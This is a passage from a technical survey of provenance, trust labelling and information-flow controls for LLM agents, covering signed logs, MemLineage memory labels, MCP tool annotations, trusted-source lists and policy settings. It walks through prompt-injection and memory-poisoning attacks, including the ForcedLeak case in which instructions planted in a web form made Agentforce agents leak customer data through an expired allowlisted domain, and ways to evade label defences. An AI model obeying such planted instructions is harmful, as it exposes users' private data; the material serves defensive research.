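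*Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) applies this structure to chains of agents. Each agent signs an event that describes its action and adds it to an append-only log. The log regularly publishes a signed root with the log's size and the time. It can supply proofs that an event is present, as well as consistency proofs, which show that a later version of the log only added events to an earlier one.

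Their example comes from FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government authorises cloud services for federal agencies. Its first three hops between participants are these:

| Event | Signer | What the event records | Earlier event it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| E₀ | A human official | Approval of which systems are in scope | None |
| E₁ | Coordinator agent | Start of the workflow | E₀ |
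| E₂ | Inventory agent | Hash of the list of systems it collected | E₁ |
| E₃ | Scanner agent | Hash of the security scan report | A compliance officer's signed approval of E₂ |

An outside assessor starts from E₃ and works back to the official's approval, E₀. For each event, the assessor verifies the signature with the signer's public key, obtains proof that the event is in the log, and follows the pointer to the previous event. If someone later removes a server from the inventory, the inventory no longer matches the hash in E₂. If the coordinator started work without approval, the assessor finds no valid E₀.

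A service called the proof server can collect these proofs and sign the bundle. An assessor who checks only that signature, without recomputing the proofs, relies on the server to have checked them. The example's formulas compute each root by hashing the previous root with the new event, which gives a hash chain. Proving an early event against the latest root would then require every later event, so the example loses a tree's short proofs. Malkapuram and colleagues give the logarithmic growth rate but no measured times.

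They also claim that agents in this workflow cannot fabricate evidence without detection. The log exposes changes made after an event enters it, but if the inventory agent leaves out a server before computing the hash, the agent's signature, the log proofs and the pointers are all still valid.

### MemLineage: keeping labels on memories

An agent's memory can obscure where data came from even when no message leaves the agent. Suppose an agent reads an unknown vendor's document in one session, saves a summary, and retrieves only the summary in a later session. The summary has a valid signature from a registered writer, although its content came from the vendor.

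Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage stores each memory entry's history with the entry. Each entry records its writer, hashes of the source data and of the prompt, a trust level, the entries it derives from (its parents), the time and a nonce. The writer signs all these fields, and the software adds the entry to a Merkle log. The trust levels are 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted material, 2 for derived from untrusted material and 3 for external.

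A new entry c takes its level from its parents:

trust(c) = the maximum of trust(p) over all parents p with w(p, c) > τ

The weight w(p, c), between 0 and 1, estimates how strongly parent p influenced the entry, and the deployer sets the threshold τ. The simplest method gives weight 1 to everything in the prompt, much like the cautious rule in FIDES. A more selective method uses a second language model to estimate each weight.

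When the agent retrieves memories, the software drops any entry whose signature or log proof fails and attaches the trust level to the rest. Before a sensitive call such as a payment, a monitor checks the trust levels of the memories that the call's arguments came from. The agent can still use an external document to answer a question. If a payment's recipient comes from external text but a trusted bill names the right one, the monitor can substitute the recipient from the bill instead of refusing the payment.

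For the main test, Ouyang and Hou used a scripted agent and fixed attacks, so any difference between runs came from the defence. In one attack, an outsider plants a memory under an unregistered key. In another, planted material enters by a legitimate route and is signed with the agent's own key. In a third, the agent itself writes the harmful memory while summarising an untrusted source.

| Defence | Unregistered key | Agent's key on planted text | Agent's own summary |
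|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures and log only | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The table shows that the mechanism works as designed, but the tests behind it used no live model or adapting attacker, so it does not measure how often attacks would succeed in practice. The live tests were small. In a two-session task with GPT-5.3-Codex, the unprotected agent made the unwanted tool call in 5 of 20 trials, and the agent with MemLineage never made it. With GPT-5.4 mini, the unprotected agent made the call in 2 of 10 trials, and the agent with MemLineage again never did. GPT-5.2 never made the call under any defence.

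Ouyang and Hou also tried six attacked banking tasks from AgentDojo with an agent set up to trust tool output. All six attacks succeeded with no defence and with signatures alone, and none succeeded with MemLineage. The agent also completed four of the six original tasks when the monitor could substitute trusted values, compared with two when the monitor could only refuse. The trusted values were the benchmark's correct answers, standing in for authenticated bills, so a real deployment would first have to label such sources reliably.

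The result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose the second model gives the first link in a chain of summaries a weight of 0.9 and each later link 70% of the previous link's weight. The fifth link then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. With τ = 0.30, the untrusted label survives four links and disappears at the fifth. A lower threshold is therefore safer. When no parent exceeds the threshold, MemLineage treats the entry as trusted by default. This choice is permissive in security terms, although Ouyang and Hou call it conservative.

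Three methods got past the default settings: leaving a parent out of the record, pushing its weight below the threshold, and summarizing the text enough times. Stricter settings blocked all three. However, a rule against sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded parent also blocked a legitimate email instruction that the user had saved directly. The rule would still allow an action based on an entry that lists a trusted parent but omits an untrusted one.

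The cryptography adds little delay. Signing an entry takes about 27 microseconds and verifying it about 81. A complete write takes 0.21 milliseconds, and checking and labelling eight retrieved entries takes 0.72 milliseconds, while a call to a large language model typically takes hundreds of milliseconds. Merkle proofs may be a problem for large memories, because producing one took 16 microseconds with 16 entries and 299 microseconds with 256. This eighteenfold increase suggests that the software recomputes much of the tree for each proof. Ouyang and Hou attribute the increase to the extra levels of the tree, but the number of levels only doubles, from four to eight.

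### Truth, completeness and unrecorded inputs

Software determines the contents of every record described so far, and signing works as well on a false statement as on a true one. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds NovaFabric's signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

His design also separates integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the record since the software sealed it, from completeness, meaning that the record contains everything it should. NovaFabric signs the record of a whole run, timestamps it and enters it in a Merkle log. An auditor who has kept an earlier signed root can then prove that someone deleted or replaced a logged run, but can't use the log to detect a run that was never entered.

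Because NovaFabric must never stall the agent it records, it may drop or summarise events when local storage fills up or the collecting service is unreachable. This leaves a partial record with a valid signature. In tests on ten scenarios, NovaFabric captured every expected model call and every expected call made through MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. However, its completeness was only 0.652 (95% confidence interval ±0.064) when measured against all the types of evidence that each scenario called for, because the software does not yet capture some types of event. In separate tests, verification rejected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried.

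Missing inputs are especially hard to notice because nobody can reliably infer them from a model's output. Suppose the supplier's agent reads a cached web page through a route its logging software doesn't cover. The agent's message to the customer might depend entirely on that page, while the signed record lists only the supplier's finance system as a source. Every signature and hash in the record would still verify, and the customer could not discover the page by checking the record.

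### The Chain Verifiability Theorem

Rerunning the model is one way to check for inputs missing from the record. If the same model produces the same output from the recorded inputs, any unrecorded input probably made little difference. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) uses such replays mainly to test whether an agent ran the model it declared. A signature check would not catch a compromised agent that ran a different model and signed the output with its valid key.

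The Chain Verifiability Theorem concerns a chain v₀ → v₁ → … → vₙ, in which v₀ is a person or organisation and the others are agents, each working on the output of the one before. It states that if vₖ is the first agent whose computation nobody can verify, then nobody can verify that the output of any agent after vₖ came from a legitimate computation starting at v₀, even if each later agent is fully verifiable on its own.

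The proof starts with vₖ, the agent that nobody can check. It may have run a different model and produced o′ where the declared model would have produced o. Replaying the next agent can confirm that it processed o′ correctly, but not that it should have received o′. The same argument applies to each later agent. If the second of four agents is unverifiable, replaying the third and fourth shows only that they correctly processed an input that may be wrong.

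The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- People and organisations in the chain are honest, although an attacker may control some agents.
- Nobody can forge signatures or find two inputs with the same hash.
- The previous participant signs a hash of what it sent, so the next agent cannot invent a convenient input for the replay.
- Nothing between vₖ and the later agents independently re-establishes trust, such as a human review, a second execution or hardware attestation.

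The theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from these definitions and concerns what someone can verify. The unverifiable agent may have behaved perfectly, and all the signatures in the chain can be valid, even though verification of the computation stops at vₖ.

A missing record has a similar effect. If the log doesn't record what v₂ sent to v₃, nobody has an authenticated input with which to replay v₃. Zhou therefore measures how far verification reaches by the first unverifiable agent or missing record in the chain. If v₅ is unverifiable and the record of v₂'s message to v₃ is missing, verification breaks down at v₃.

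How well replay works depends on the model. Zhou ran 100 prompts ten times each on nine models, using the settings that should make output most repeatable, and compared the answers character by character. The average match between runs of the same model ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. The average match between models from different providers was 0.114. Zhou recommends putting the most repeatable models in the middle of a chain, where a break affects more agents, and the least repeatable ones at the ends.

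Passing replays also gives only statistical assurance. If a substituted model passes 50 independent tests, Zhou can conclude with 99% confidence that it would fail on at most about 9% of similar prompts. An attacker who wants to change one supplier's bank details needs a far lower failure rate than that. For prose, Zhou suggests accepting a character match as low as 0.10 to allow for rewording, so a long message with one altered account number would pass easily.

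In Zhou's measurements, checking certificates and adding a log entry take about 0.62 milliseconds per tool call, or 0.1% to 1.2% of a typical call's duration. Replay takes far longer because the verifier has to run the model again.

A replay can match the record exactly even when the output is harmful. If an agent's recorded input includes a poisoned web page and its declared model follows the page's instructions, running the model again gives the same harmful output. Replay alone would show only that the agent did what it declared, though the log can help an investigator find where the page entered the chain.

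## Lists of trusted sources and how they go wrong

A signature or a replay can show that the supplier's agent did what it declared, but the customer must still decide whether to believe the result. The customer records that decision in its trusted-source list. Each entry names a source and grants it something, and either the name or the grant can be wrong.

### What an entry can name

A program can match a list entry only against something it can observe, such as a web address or a key. The deployer usually means to trust something else, such as the company behind the address. The entry goes wrong when the address or key doesn't correspond to what the deployer meant to trust.

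| The entry names | What a program can check | How the entry can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A domain | The address that data comes from or goes to | The registration lapses and someone else buys it |
| A signing key | Whether the holder of the key signed the message | Someone steals the key |
| A tool server | The server's address or software package | An update changes what the tools do or which outside sources they read |
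| An organisation | A certificate that ties an agent to the organisation | Another company buys it, or it deploys agents that the receiver knows nothing about |
| A repository | Its location, and whether it is public | The owner lets more people write to it |

Broad entries need less upkeep, but they cover more than the deployer has examined. If the customer had listed the supplier as an organisation, the sales agent's message about the bank account would have counted as trusted. Messages from any agent the supplier deployed later would have counted as trusted too. An entry for a single key avoids this, but the customer has to update it whenever the supplier replaces the key.

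### What an entry can grant

An entry can give a source any of these:

- Belief in its data, so that the receiver labels what it sends as trusted for a particular kind of claim.
- Belief in its labels, so that the receiver keeps whatever labels the source attached.
- Permission to receive data with a particular confidentiality label.

Many sources should be trusted in only one of three ways: to label data accurately, to supply reliable data, or to receive confidential data. A web search service may accurately label its results as untrusted, so the customer can believe the labels without believing the pages. A backup company has to receive the customer's files, but nothing it sends should change an account number. A government register of companies is a good source for a supplier's address, but each query reveals which supplier the customer is checking, so the agent should not send it the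 name of a company in a confidential deal.

A list of trusted sources should have separate entries for who may receive data from an agent and whose messages the agent may act on. If the list had a single "trusted" setting, an administrator who added a backup company so that the agent could send it files would also let that company change bank details by messaging the agent.

Belief in a sender's labels needs the most care because it lets the sender vouch for other people's data. A supplier with this permission could forward a stranger's email labeled "trusted", and the customer's monitor would accept the label. The customer can limit the permission to certain kinds of claim, as it does with belief in data.

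A label that only adds restrictions is safe to accept from anyone. If an unknown sender marks its own message as private, the receiver loses at most some convenience by respecting the mark. Let ℓ_d be the label that the receiver would give the message by default and ℓ_s the label that the sender attached. The receiver can then use

ℓ_d ⊔ ℓ_s if it does not believe the sender's labels, and ℓ_s if it does

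With a default of untrusted, an unlisted sender's "trusted" mark has no effect, because untrusted ⊔ trusted = untrusted.

### The GitHub MCP server's rule

GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets agents read and change code repositories. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to the server's results, and a deployer can turn these labels on with a setting. As mentioned earlier, results from public repositories are labeled public and untrusted, and results from private repositories are labeled private and trusted.

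Researchers had already demonstrated the kind of attack that these labels address. An outsider opens an issue in a company's public repository and asks for information from a private one. An employee's agent, which can read both, handles the issue and posts the private information as a public comment.

With labels, the agent's context is untrusted and public after it reads the issue. When it then reads a file from the private repository, the combined label becomes untrusted and private. The policy in Microsoft's example forbids posting to a public channel from a context with that label, so the monitor blocks the comment. An agent that works only in public repositories can finish without asking anyone, because it has nothing private to leak. So can an agent that works only in private repositories, because it reads nothing that the rule marks as untrusted.

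The rule uses a repository's visibility to decide both who may read its content and whether to trust that content. Visibility is good evidence of who may read the content, but its integrity depends on who can write it. A deployer who adopts the rule therefore trusts every employee, contractor and automated account that can add a file or an issue to a private repository, and also trusts GitHub to attach the labels correctly. If an owner makes a public repository private, any old issues from strangers become trusted, although nobody has reviewed them. The rule also treats files in a public repository as untrusted even if only the company's own engineers can change them, but this error is less dangerous.

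"Private" is also a coarse confidentiality label, because two private repositories may have different readers. An agent could copy salary data from one into another that the whole engineering department can read, without the label changing. A label that listed the permitted readers would catch this.

Microsoft has also released a gateway, a program that sits between agents and MCP servers, for trying out more detailed labels. For each tool, the deployer writes a function that computes the result's label from the labels of the arguments. The deployer then doesn't have to trust labels from the server, but must write and maintain a function for every tool.

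### MCP tool annotations

MCP has an older and simpler way for servers to describe their tools. A server can attach tool annotations, which are optional hints about each tool's behaviour. A March 2026 blog post from the Model Context Protocol project lists the four that concern behaviour:

| Hint | What it describes | Value if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | False |
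| destructiveHint | Whether its changes may delete or overwrite something | True |
| idempotentHint | Whether repeating a call has no further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | Whether the tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | True |

Servers declare these hints about themselves. When the protocol's developers reviewed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients (the programs that run agents and connect to servers) could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with a flag it could not trust. Basil Hosmer, who wrote the proposal, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title.

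Their objection is stronger because the default values already assume the worst on every count. A server that departs from them can only make a client less cautious. Marking a tool as destructive changes nothing for a client that applies the defaults, but marking it as read-only can lead the client to relax its checks, so a malicious server has every reason to mark its tools as read-only. A warning from an unknown server still has some value for clients that do not apply the defaults.

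The developers compromised by calling every annotation a hint. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted "unless they come from trusted servers". Supporters of annotations reply that many servers can meet this condition. For example, a company that runs its own MCP servers behind a login knows who wrote the annotations and can base policy on them. Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* adds that reliable annotations let a deployer's software consider all the tools in a session together without assuming the worst about each. Stacklok is a vendor in this market, but the argument is sound for vetted servers.

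The reply depends on clients keeping a list of trusted servers, and the specification lets each client decide how. The MCP project acknowledges in its post that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust. A user who installs a server to try one tool therefore in effect trusts all its labels. Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, reports that the coding assistant VS Code Copilot asks for confirmation before running any tool that its server has not marked as read-only. A false read-only label could therefore remove this safeguard.

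Microsoft suggests that deployers could use annotations to add flow control to existing servers. The monitor would always allow tools marked as both read-only and closed-world (dealing with no outside parties). It would allow read-only, open-world tools only when all the arguments are public, and it would treat the results of open-world tools as untrusted. A server that falsely declared its tool read-only and closed-world could therefore receive private data, and the monitor would not treat its results as untrusted. These rules are suitable only for servers whose annotations the deployer trusts.

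A server can also supply wrong information without anyone intending to deceive. The MCP project notes that "external" may mean outside the company's network or outside the user's computer, depending on where the server runs. Dumbris, who develops software that sits between agents and MCP servers, points out that openWorldHint also combines two risks, reading untrusted content and sending data out. A proposed egressHint would mark sending separately.

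The MCP project concludes that annotations can inform a decision but can't enforce one. A deployer who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out should use network controls or a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software).

### SEP-1913: annotations on data

Tool annotations describe a tool before it runs, but the same search tool may return a public page on one call and a confidential file on the next. SEP-1913, a proposed change to MCP (SEP stands for Specification Enhancement Proposal), would let servers annotate the data itself. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote it after their companies found gaps while running MCP in production.

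Morrow (2025) linked a summary of the main features to *SEP-1862*, another of his proposals. A server could mark a result as sensitive, private, from the open world or possibly malicious, and could attribute it to its sources. It could also mark each search result separately. Clients could attach the same kind of information to their requests to describe the data they were sending.

In Dumbris's summary of how the marks would propagate, a session's sensitivity can rise but never fall. Yes-or-no hints combine by union, so a mark on any one result applies to the whole session, and attributions accumulate. If an agent reads a public document of low sensitivity from source A and then a private document of high sensitivity from source B, the session becomes private and highly sensitive, with A and B as its sources.

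These rules work like a least upper bound. As summarized, they never lower a mark, so a deployer would need to add a way to declassify data.

Servers would still write the marks themselves. A client can safely accept "private" or "possibly malicious" from an unlisted server, because those marks add restrictions. But it can't treat a missing mark as evidence that the data is public or harmless, because the server could have left the mark out by mistake or on purpose.

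SEP-1913 is not part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter* of April 2026, which set up a group to study these proposals, lists it as a draft and leaves open whether the protocol should annotate tool responses at all. MCP's official index of proposals, with entries up to 5 October 2026, does not include SEP-1913 among the accepted or finalised proposals.

Before formal review, a proposal needs a sponsor, usually one of the project's working groups. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, maintainers mark a proposal dormant and close it if it has no sponsor after 180 days. Acceptance also requires a working prototype. In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, the contributor kapil8811 has offered Python code that includes the propagation rules and a multi-agent demonstration. For now, a deployer can experiment with these marks but cannot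 expect other organisations' servers to send them.

### ForcedLeak: an expired domain on the list

Even a well-chosen entry can go wrong later. In 2025, security researchers at Noma Labs found that an outsider could make Salesforce's Agentforce agents leak customer data. They called the flaw ForcedLeak and rated its severity 9.4 out of 10 in their account of 25 September (reposted as *ForcedLeak* by Nytro, 2025).

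The attack began with a public web form that companies use to collect sales enquiries. An outsider could put instructions in the form, and an agent that later processed the enquiry could follow them. The agent could then put customer data in an image's web address, so that loading the image sent the data to whoever controlled that address.

Salesforce's Content Security Policy, a list of domains from which a page may load content, should have prevented this last step by blocking images from an attacker's server. But one domain on the list had expired. Noma's researchers bought it for about five dollars, and the check accepted their server because the domain was still listed.

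The permitted-flow policy could fail in the same way, because the monitor has to use a list to identify the destination's readers. Microsoft recommends treating links to unlisted hosts as public channels, which would block private data from going to an unknown domain, but this domain was listed. An encrypted connection would not have revealed the problem either, because a domain's new owner can obtain a valid certificate for it.

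Salesforce learned of the flaw on 28 July 2025 and deployed its main fix on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and began checking web addresses in the agents' output against a trusted list. The new check covers a route the old one missed, but it also relies on a list that someone must keep current.

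Besides the list, Noma blamed weak validation of what entered the agent's context and a model that followed instructions too readily. If the agent had labelled the form's text as untrusted, a trusted-action policy could have stopped the attack whether or not the domain was on the list, provided the policy treated loading an image as a consequential action.

### Expiry and changes of ownership

An entry should expire before the name in it can change owners. For a domain, the customer can set the entry to expire before the registration does and renew it only after confirming who owns the domain. An entry that named a signing key would still have been safe after the domain was sold, because the buyer would not have had the private key.

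If a competitor buys a supplier, the supplier's domain, keys and certificates still work, but different people decide what its agents may do. Signature checks would not reveal the change, so the customer needs a contract that requires notice of a sale, or a person who regularly reviews the list of trusted sources. A software update can similarly change how a tool server behaves. Dumbris suggests that a program between the agent and the server could flag any change in the server's annotations since the last session. This would detect a tool that was no longer labelled read-only, but not one whose behaviour had changed while its label stayed the same.

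Removing an entry affects only future messages. Data that arrived earlier may still be in the agent's memory with a trusted label. To find it, the customer needs a record of which entry each label came from. The trade publication Salesforce Ben reports that Noma advised companies to search their existing sales enquiries for suspicious submissions, since fixing the list would not remove instructions that an outsider had already planted.

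### Explicit grants between organisations

A list can also require partners to authorise each relationship in a signed document with an end date. *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026) proposes this for agents that start other agents across company boundaries. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. The draft has no standing as a standard, and this version expires on 8 March 2027.

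In Trujillo's design, each agent has a template, a signed description of what it may do and which other agents it may start. A registry holds the templates and issues certificates to the agents. By default, an agent can start only agents in its own organisation. To make an exception, the organisation that owns a template signs a cross-organisation grant. The grant identifies both organisations and the template, and it has fields for the permitted scopes (named permissions such as "read:invoices"), the number of times the partner may start the agent, and a lifetime.

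For example, the supplier might let the customer's main agent start the supplier's invoice-lookup agent. When the request arrives, the registry checks the following:

1. The customer's agent may start other agents, and its certificate lists this one.
2. The template is registered and current, and the supplier has issued a grant that names the customer.
3. The customer's current policy also allows its agent to start this one.
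4. The customer's agent already holds every scope it requests for the new agent.
5. The customer's agent has not reached its limit on running agents, and no copy of the requested agent is already active.

If any check fails, the registry refuses the request and logs the reason. Otherwise, it issues a certificate containing the grant's identifier. The supplier can revoke the grant without the customer's consent, and the registry can then find and revoke every certificate it issued under that grant. Certificates last at most seven days, and Trujillo recommends no more than one, so an agent cannot keep its authority for long even if notice of the revocation is slow to arrive.

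If a partnership's grant had a sensible end date, these rules would prevent it from staying in force just because everyone forgot it. They control which agents may start and with which permissions. Trujillo leaves the agents' behaviour and the meaning of each scope to other systems. The customer would still need its own entry to decide whether to believe the account number from the invoice-lookup agent.

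### The sender and the origin

A list entry identifies the sender of the data, but the risk may come from the data's original source. If a support worker copies a customer's email into an issue in a private repository, the email becomes trusted under GitHub's rule, even though a stranger wrote it. This can happen when the entry is current, the company owns the repository and the worker does nothing unusual. Removing the repository from the list would fix the problem, but it would also make everything colleagues wrote there untrusted. Untrusted text can also become trusted by passing through a listed tool.

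SEP-1913's attributions could help by showing the receiver where each item came from, but the receiver would have to trust the sender to report this accurately. That is harder when the sender is an agent, because an agent may combine several sources and rewrite them in its own words. Even if the customer lists the supplier's finance agent as a trusted source, it cannot list everyone whose emails that agent reads.

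## What the deployer's policy decides

Once a message has been through the signature and list checks and has a label, the deployer's policy still has to settle four questions:

- Which actions require trusted data?
- Who may receive data with a given confidentiality label?
- Who may endorse untrusted data or declassify private data, and under what conditions?
- When should the monitor ask a person instead of allowing or blocking an action?

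Deciding which actions need a trusted context takes judgement. In its tests on simulated websites, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* requires a trusted context for clicking, typing and going to a new page. It lets the agent hover, scroll and open new tabs in any context, on the assumption that attackers cannot exploit those actions. A deployer can easily misjudge which actions are safe. In ForcedLeak, loading an image was enough to send customer data out.

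### A policy for sending a Teams message

Microsoft has published a short Rego policy for a tool that posts messages to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat service. The policy uses three facts:

- whether the agent's context is trusted
- the set A of people who may read the message, taken from its confidentiality label
- the set M of people in the channel, which the monitor looks up on the Teams server

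From these it computes the set of channel members who may not read the message, M \ A. The monitor then takes the first of these branches that applies:

1. If the context is trusted, allow the message.
2. If M \ A is empty, allow the message.
3. If M \ A contains anyone, ask a person.
4. Otherwise, deny the message.

Suppose that only Alex and Priya may read the message:

| Context | Channel members | Members who may not read it | Decision |
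|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Alex, Priya, Marco | Marco | Allow |
| Untrusted | Alex, Priya | Nobody | Allow |
| Untrusted | Alex, Priya, Marco | Marco | Ask |

In the first row, Marco receives a message that he is not on the list to read. The policy allows this and is based on the same assumption as FIDES, that a release prompted only by trusted material is intentional. However, a model can also make mistakes in a trusted context. If a deployer labelled all email from colleagues as trusted, this branch would let the agent post Priya's sales figures to a channel that includes Marco. A wrong label from an upstream agent could have the same effect.

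The second branch is the permitted-flow rule, which doesn't require a trusted context, so an attacker could still make the agent post something misleading. That may be acceptable for a chat message, but a payment should require a trusted context regardless of who can read it.

In the third branch, the monitor shows a person which users would gain access. The fourth branch denies the message, as a safeguard for when the monitor lacks a fact it needs. The code applies the third branch if M \ A contains zero or more people, which is true of any set, so the monitor can reach the fourth only if it cannot evaluate the earlier branches. Microsoft does not specify what happens if the member lookup fails. A deployer should test this, because if a failed lookup returned an empty list, M \ A would also be empty and the second branch would allow the message.

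The lookup provides information missing from the labels, because people join and leave channels after the agent has labelled its data. Microsoft extended Rego to allow this by letting a policy call tools that only read data and don't interact with outside parties. A tool server can also supply a policy with each tool's description. If a deployer adopts that policy without reading it, the tool's maker decides when the tool may run.

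### Robust declassification

The Teams policy is an example of robust declassification, which means untrusted data must not trigger a release of private data. The monitor automatically gives new readers access only when the context is trusted. If the context is untrusted, an attacker may be able to make the agent request a release, but a person has to approve it.

The protection then depends on what that person sees. Under a rule like this, an attacker cannot stop the monitor from requesting approval, because that decision depends on labels. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* warns that an attacker might manipulate the information in the approval request. It suggests showing the labels and the data's origin, which the attacker cannot change. The message in the Teams policy identifies the new readers only by their account IDs, so a useful dialog would need to show their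 names instead.

### When an endorsement has no effect

Endorsement needs similar protection, because an attacker who could steer an agent into endorsing data would not need to get past any other check. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, give the rule that their LLMbda calculus uses to prevent this. An endorse instruction takes a value with label ℓ_v and a target label ℓ_t. The value stays the same, and its new label is

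pc ⊔ ⟨I(ℓ_t), C(ℓ_v)⟩

I and C stand for the integrity and confidentiality parts of a label. The program-counter label, pc, combines the labels of all the decisions that led the program to this instruction.

An endorsement gives a value the target's integrity, which can turn untrusted data into trusted data, but it keeps the value's original confidentiality, so it cannot make a secret public. Combining the result with pc ensures that it is never more trusted than the decisions that led to the endorsement. If untrusted data determined whether the program reached the endorsement, pc is untrusted, so the endorsement still runs but its result is untrusted.

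Garby and colleagues check the rule with six small programs:

| What the program does | Result |
|---|---|
| Endorses an untrusted value | The value becomes trusted |
| Endorses a secret password | The password stays secret |
| Endorses a value in a branch that untrusted data selected | The value stays untrusted |
| Does arithmetic with an endorsed number | The answer is the same as with the original number |
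| Gives a target that is not a valid label | The program stops with an error |
| Endorses a value and then runs a trust check on it | The check accepts a value it would have rejected |

The third program matters most for agents that write and run their own code. An attacker's text might lead the model to write code containing an endorse instruction. Because that code came from untrusted data, it runs with an untrusted pc and its endorsements have no effect.

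This protection fails if the agent has already endorsed the attacker's text, because code built from that text then runs with a trusted pc and its own endorsements succeed. As a remedy, Garby and colleagues propose that each endorsement add a permanent tag to the value, and that the program stop if it tries to endorse a tagged value again. Generated code may use only this restricted form of endorsement. The researchers have not yet formally stated what the tag guarantees.

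They also show how to enforce an exception for very small amounts of data, like the one in FIDES, by limiting endorsement to a short, fixed list of values. If the customer's payments agent sorts each message into one of four categories, an attacker who controls the message can at most choose the category, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of influence. The program has to endorse the category first, then discard the endorsed copy if it is not on the list. If it checked the untrusted category first, that check would make pc untrusted and the endorsement would have no effect.

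A list like this cannot cover account numbers, which the agent must endorse in banking tasks where it pays a bill found in a file. Garby and colleagues argue that the user authorised this by giving the agent the task, and that their own restrictions cannot replace that authorisation. The policy must therefore specify which user requests count as permission to endorse.

### Why deployers loosen policies

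A strict policy can stop a lot of legitimate work. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, measured this with an agent that, like CaMeL, writes a complete plan before it runs any tools. Their system then follows the labels through the plan. If any tool call would break the policy, it rejects the plan and does not try another.

On AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, turning on the label checks cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks stopped about 53% of runs, usually because the plan passed untrusted tool output to an action that required trusted data. Successful attacks fell from four to zero across 949 attacked runs. These figures may understate the checks' benefit, because fixing the plan in advance, as CaMeL also does, already stops many attacks, and the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the defence. A deployer who saw only the figures might well leave the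 checks off.

The monitor could ask a person instead of blocking the action. Frequent requests create another problem, because people start to approve them without reading. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* therefore proposes two measures of how much an agent depends on people. Let vᵢ be the number of actions in task i that fail the policy check and would need approval. Then

human-in-the-loop load = the sum of vᵢ over all tasks the agent completes

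TCR@k = the share of all tasks the agent completes with vᵢ ≤ k

TCR@0 is the task completion rate (TCR) when no approvals are given. Earlier evaluations using this measure overstated how much label checks reduce task completion, because they compared an agent with label checks that had to finish without approvals with an undefended agent that could take any action. In practice, many undefended agents, such as VS Code Copilot, also have to stop for approval.

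The experiments used AgentDojo tasks without attacks and counted the approvals that each agent would have needed. No people took part; the counts assume that a user would approve every action in a successful run. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the averages over five repetitions were as follows:

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
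| Asks only when the label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted data from the model | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, which also plans around the policy | About 17 | 59.1% |

Label checks thus reduced interruptions, even in the simplest design. Prudentia, the new agent in the paper, builds on FIDES by telling the model about the labels and the policy, so the model can look for a plan the monitor will allow. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%). Both models date from 2025, so the differences between designs are more informative than the percentages.

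Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that depends on it. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But the user must then read the email carefully enough to notice anything an attacker has added, because the agent can act on all of it without asking again. The user must still approve each declassification separately, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

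The agent needs even fewer approvals when it can do its work without reading untrusted text. On WASP, a benchmark in which agents comment on or upvote posts on simulated websites, Prudentia needed no approvals, while the basic agent averaged between 1.0 and 3.65 per task, depending on the model and the site.

### Settings that loosen enforcement in Microsoft Agent Framework

Microsoft Agent Framework, a software kit for building agents, includes an experimental version of FIDES. Microsoft's documentation lists several settings that a deployer can use to reduce blocking:

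| Setting | Default | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| enable_policy_enforcement | True | If false, the framework still tracks labels but blocks nothing |
| approval_on_violation | False | If true, a person can approve an action that breaks the policy |
| allow_untrusted_tools | None | The tools named here can run even when the context is untrusted |
| default_integrity | Untrusted | If trusted, the results of unlabelled tools count as trusted |
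| auto_hide_untrusted | True | If false, the main model reads untrusted text directly |

These settings have legitimate uses. With enforcement off, a deployer can add labels to an existing agent, see which actions the policy would have blocked, and turn enforcement on once there are few false alarms. The risk is that the deployer never turns it on. A tool that fetches web pages has to be able to run when the context is untrusted, so it belongs in allow_untrusted_tools. A payment tool doesn't belong there, because listing it would let anything that reached the agent's context influence a payment.

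By default, the framework treats the results of unlabelled tools as untrusted and public. Microsoft describes it as secure by default because of the first setting, but the second is permissive. If a developer forgot to label a payroll tool, the confidentiality check would not stop the agent from posting salaries where anyone could read them.

A developer can also endorse data without meaning to. A tool's source_integrity setting overrides the integrity its results would otherwise inherit from its inputs. If a developer set it to trusted for a tool that summarises text, every summary of a stranger's email would become trusted. Microsoft recommends the setting for tools that bring in data from outside and advises against it for tools that transform data the agent already has.

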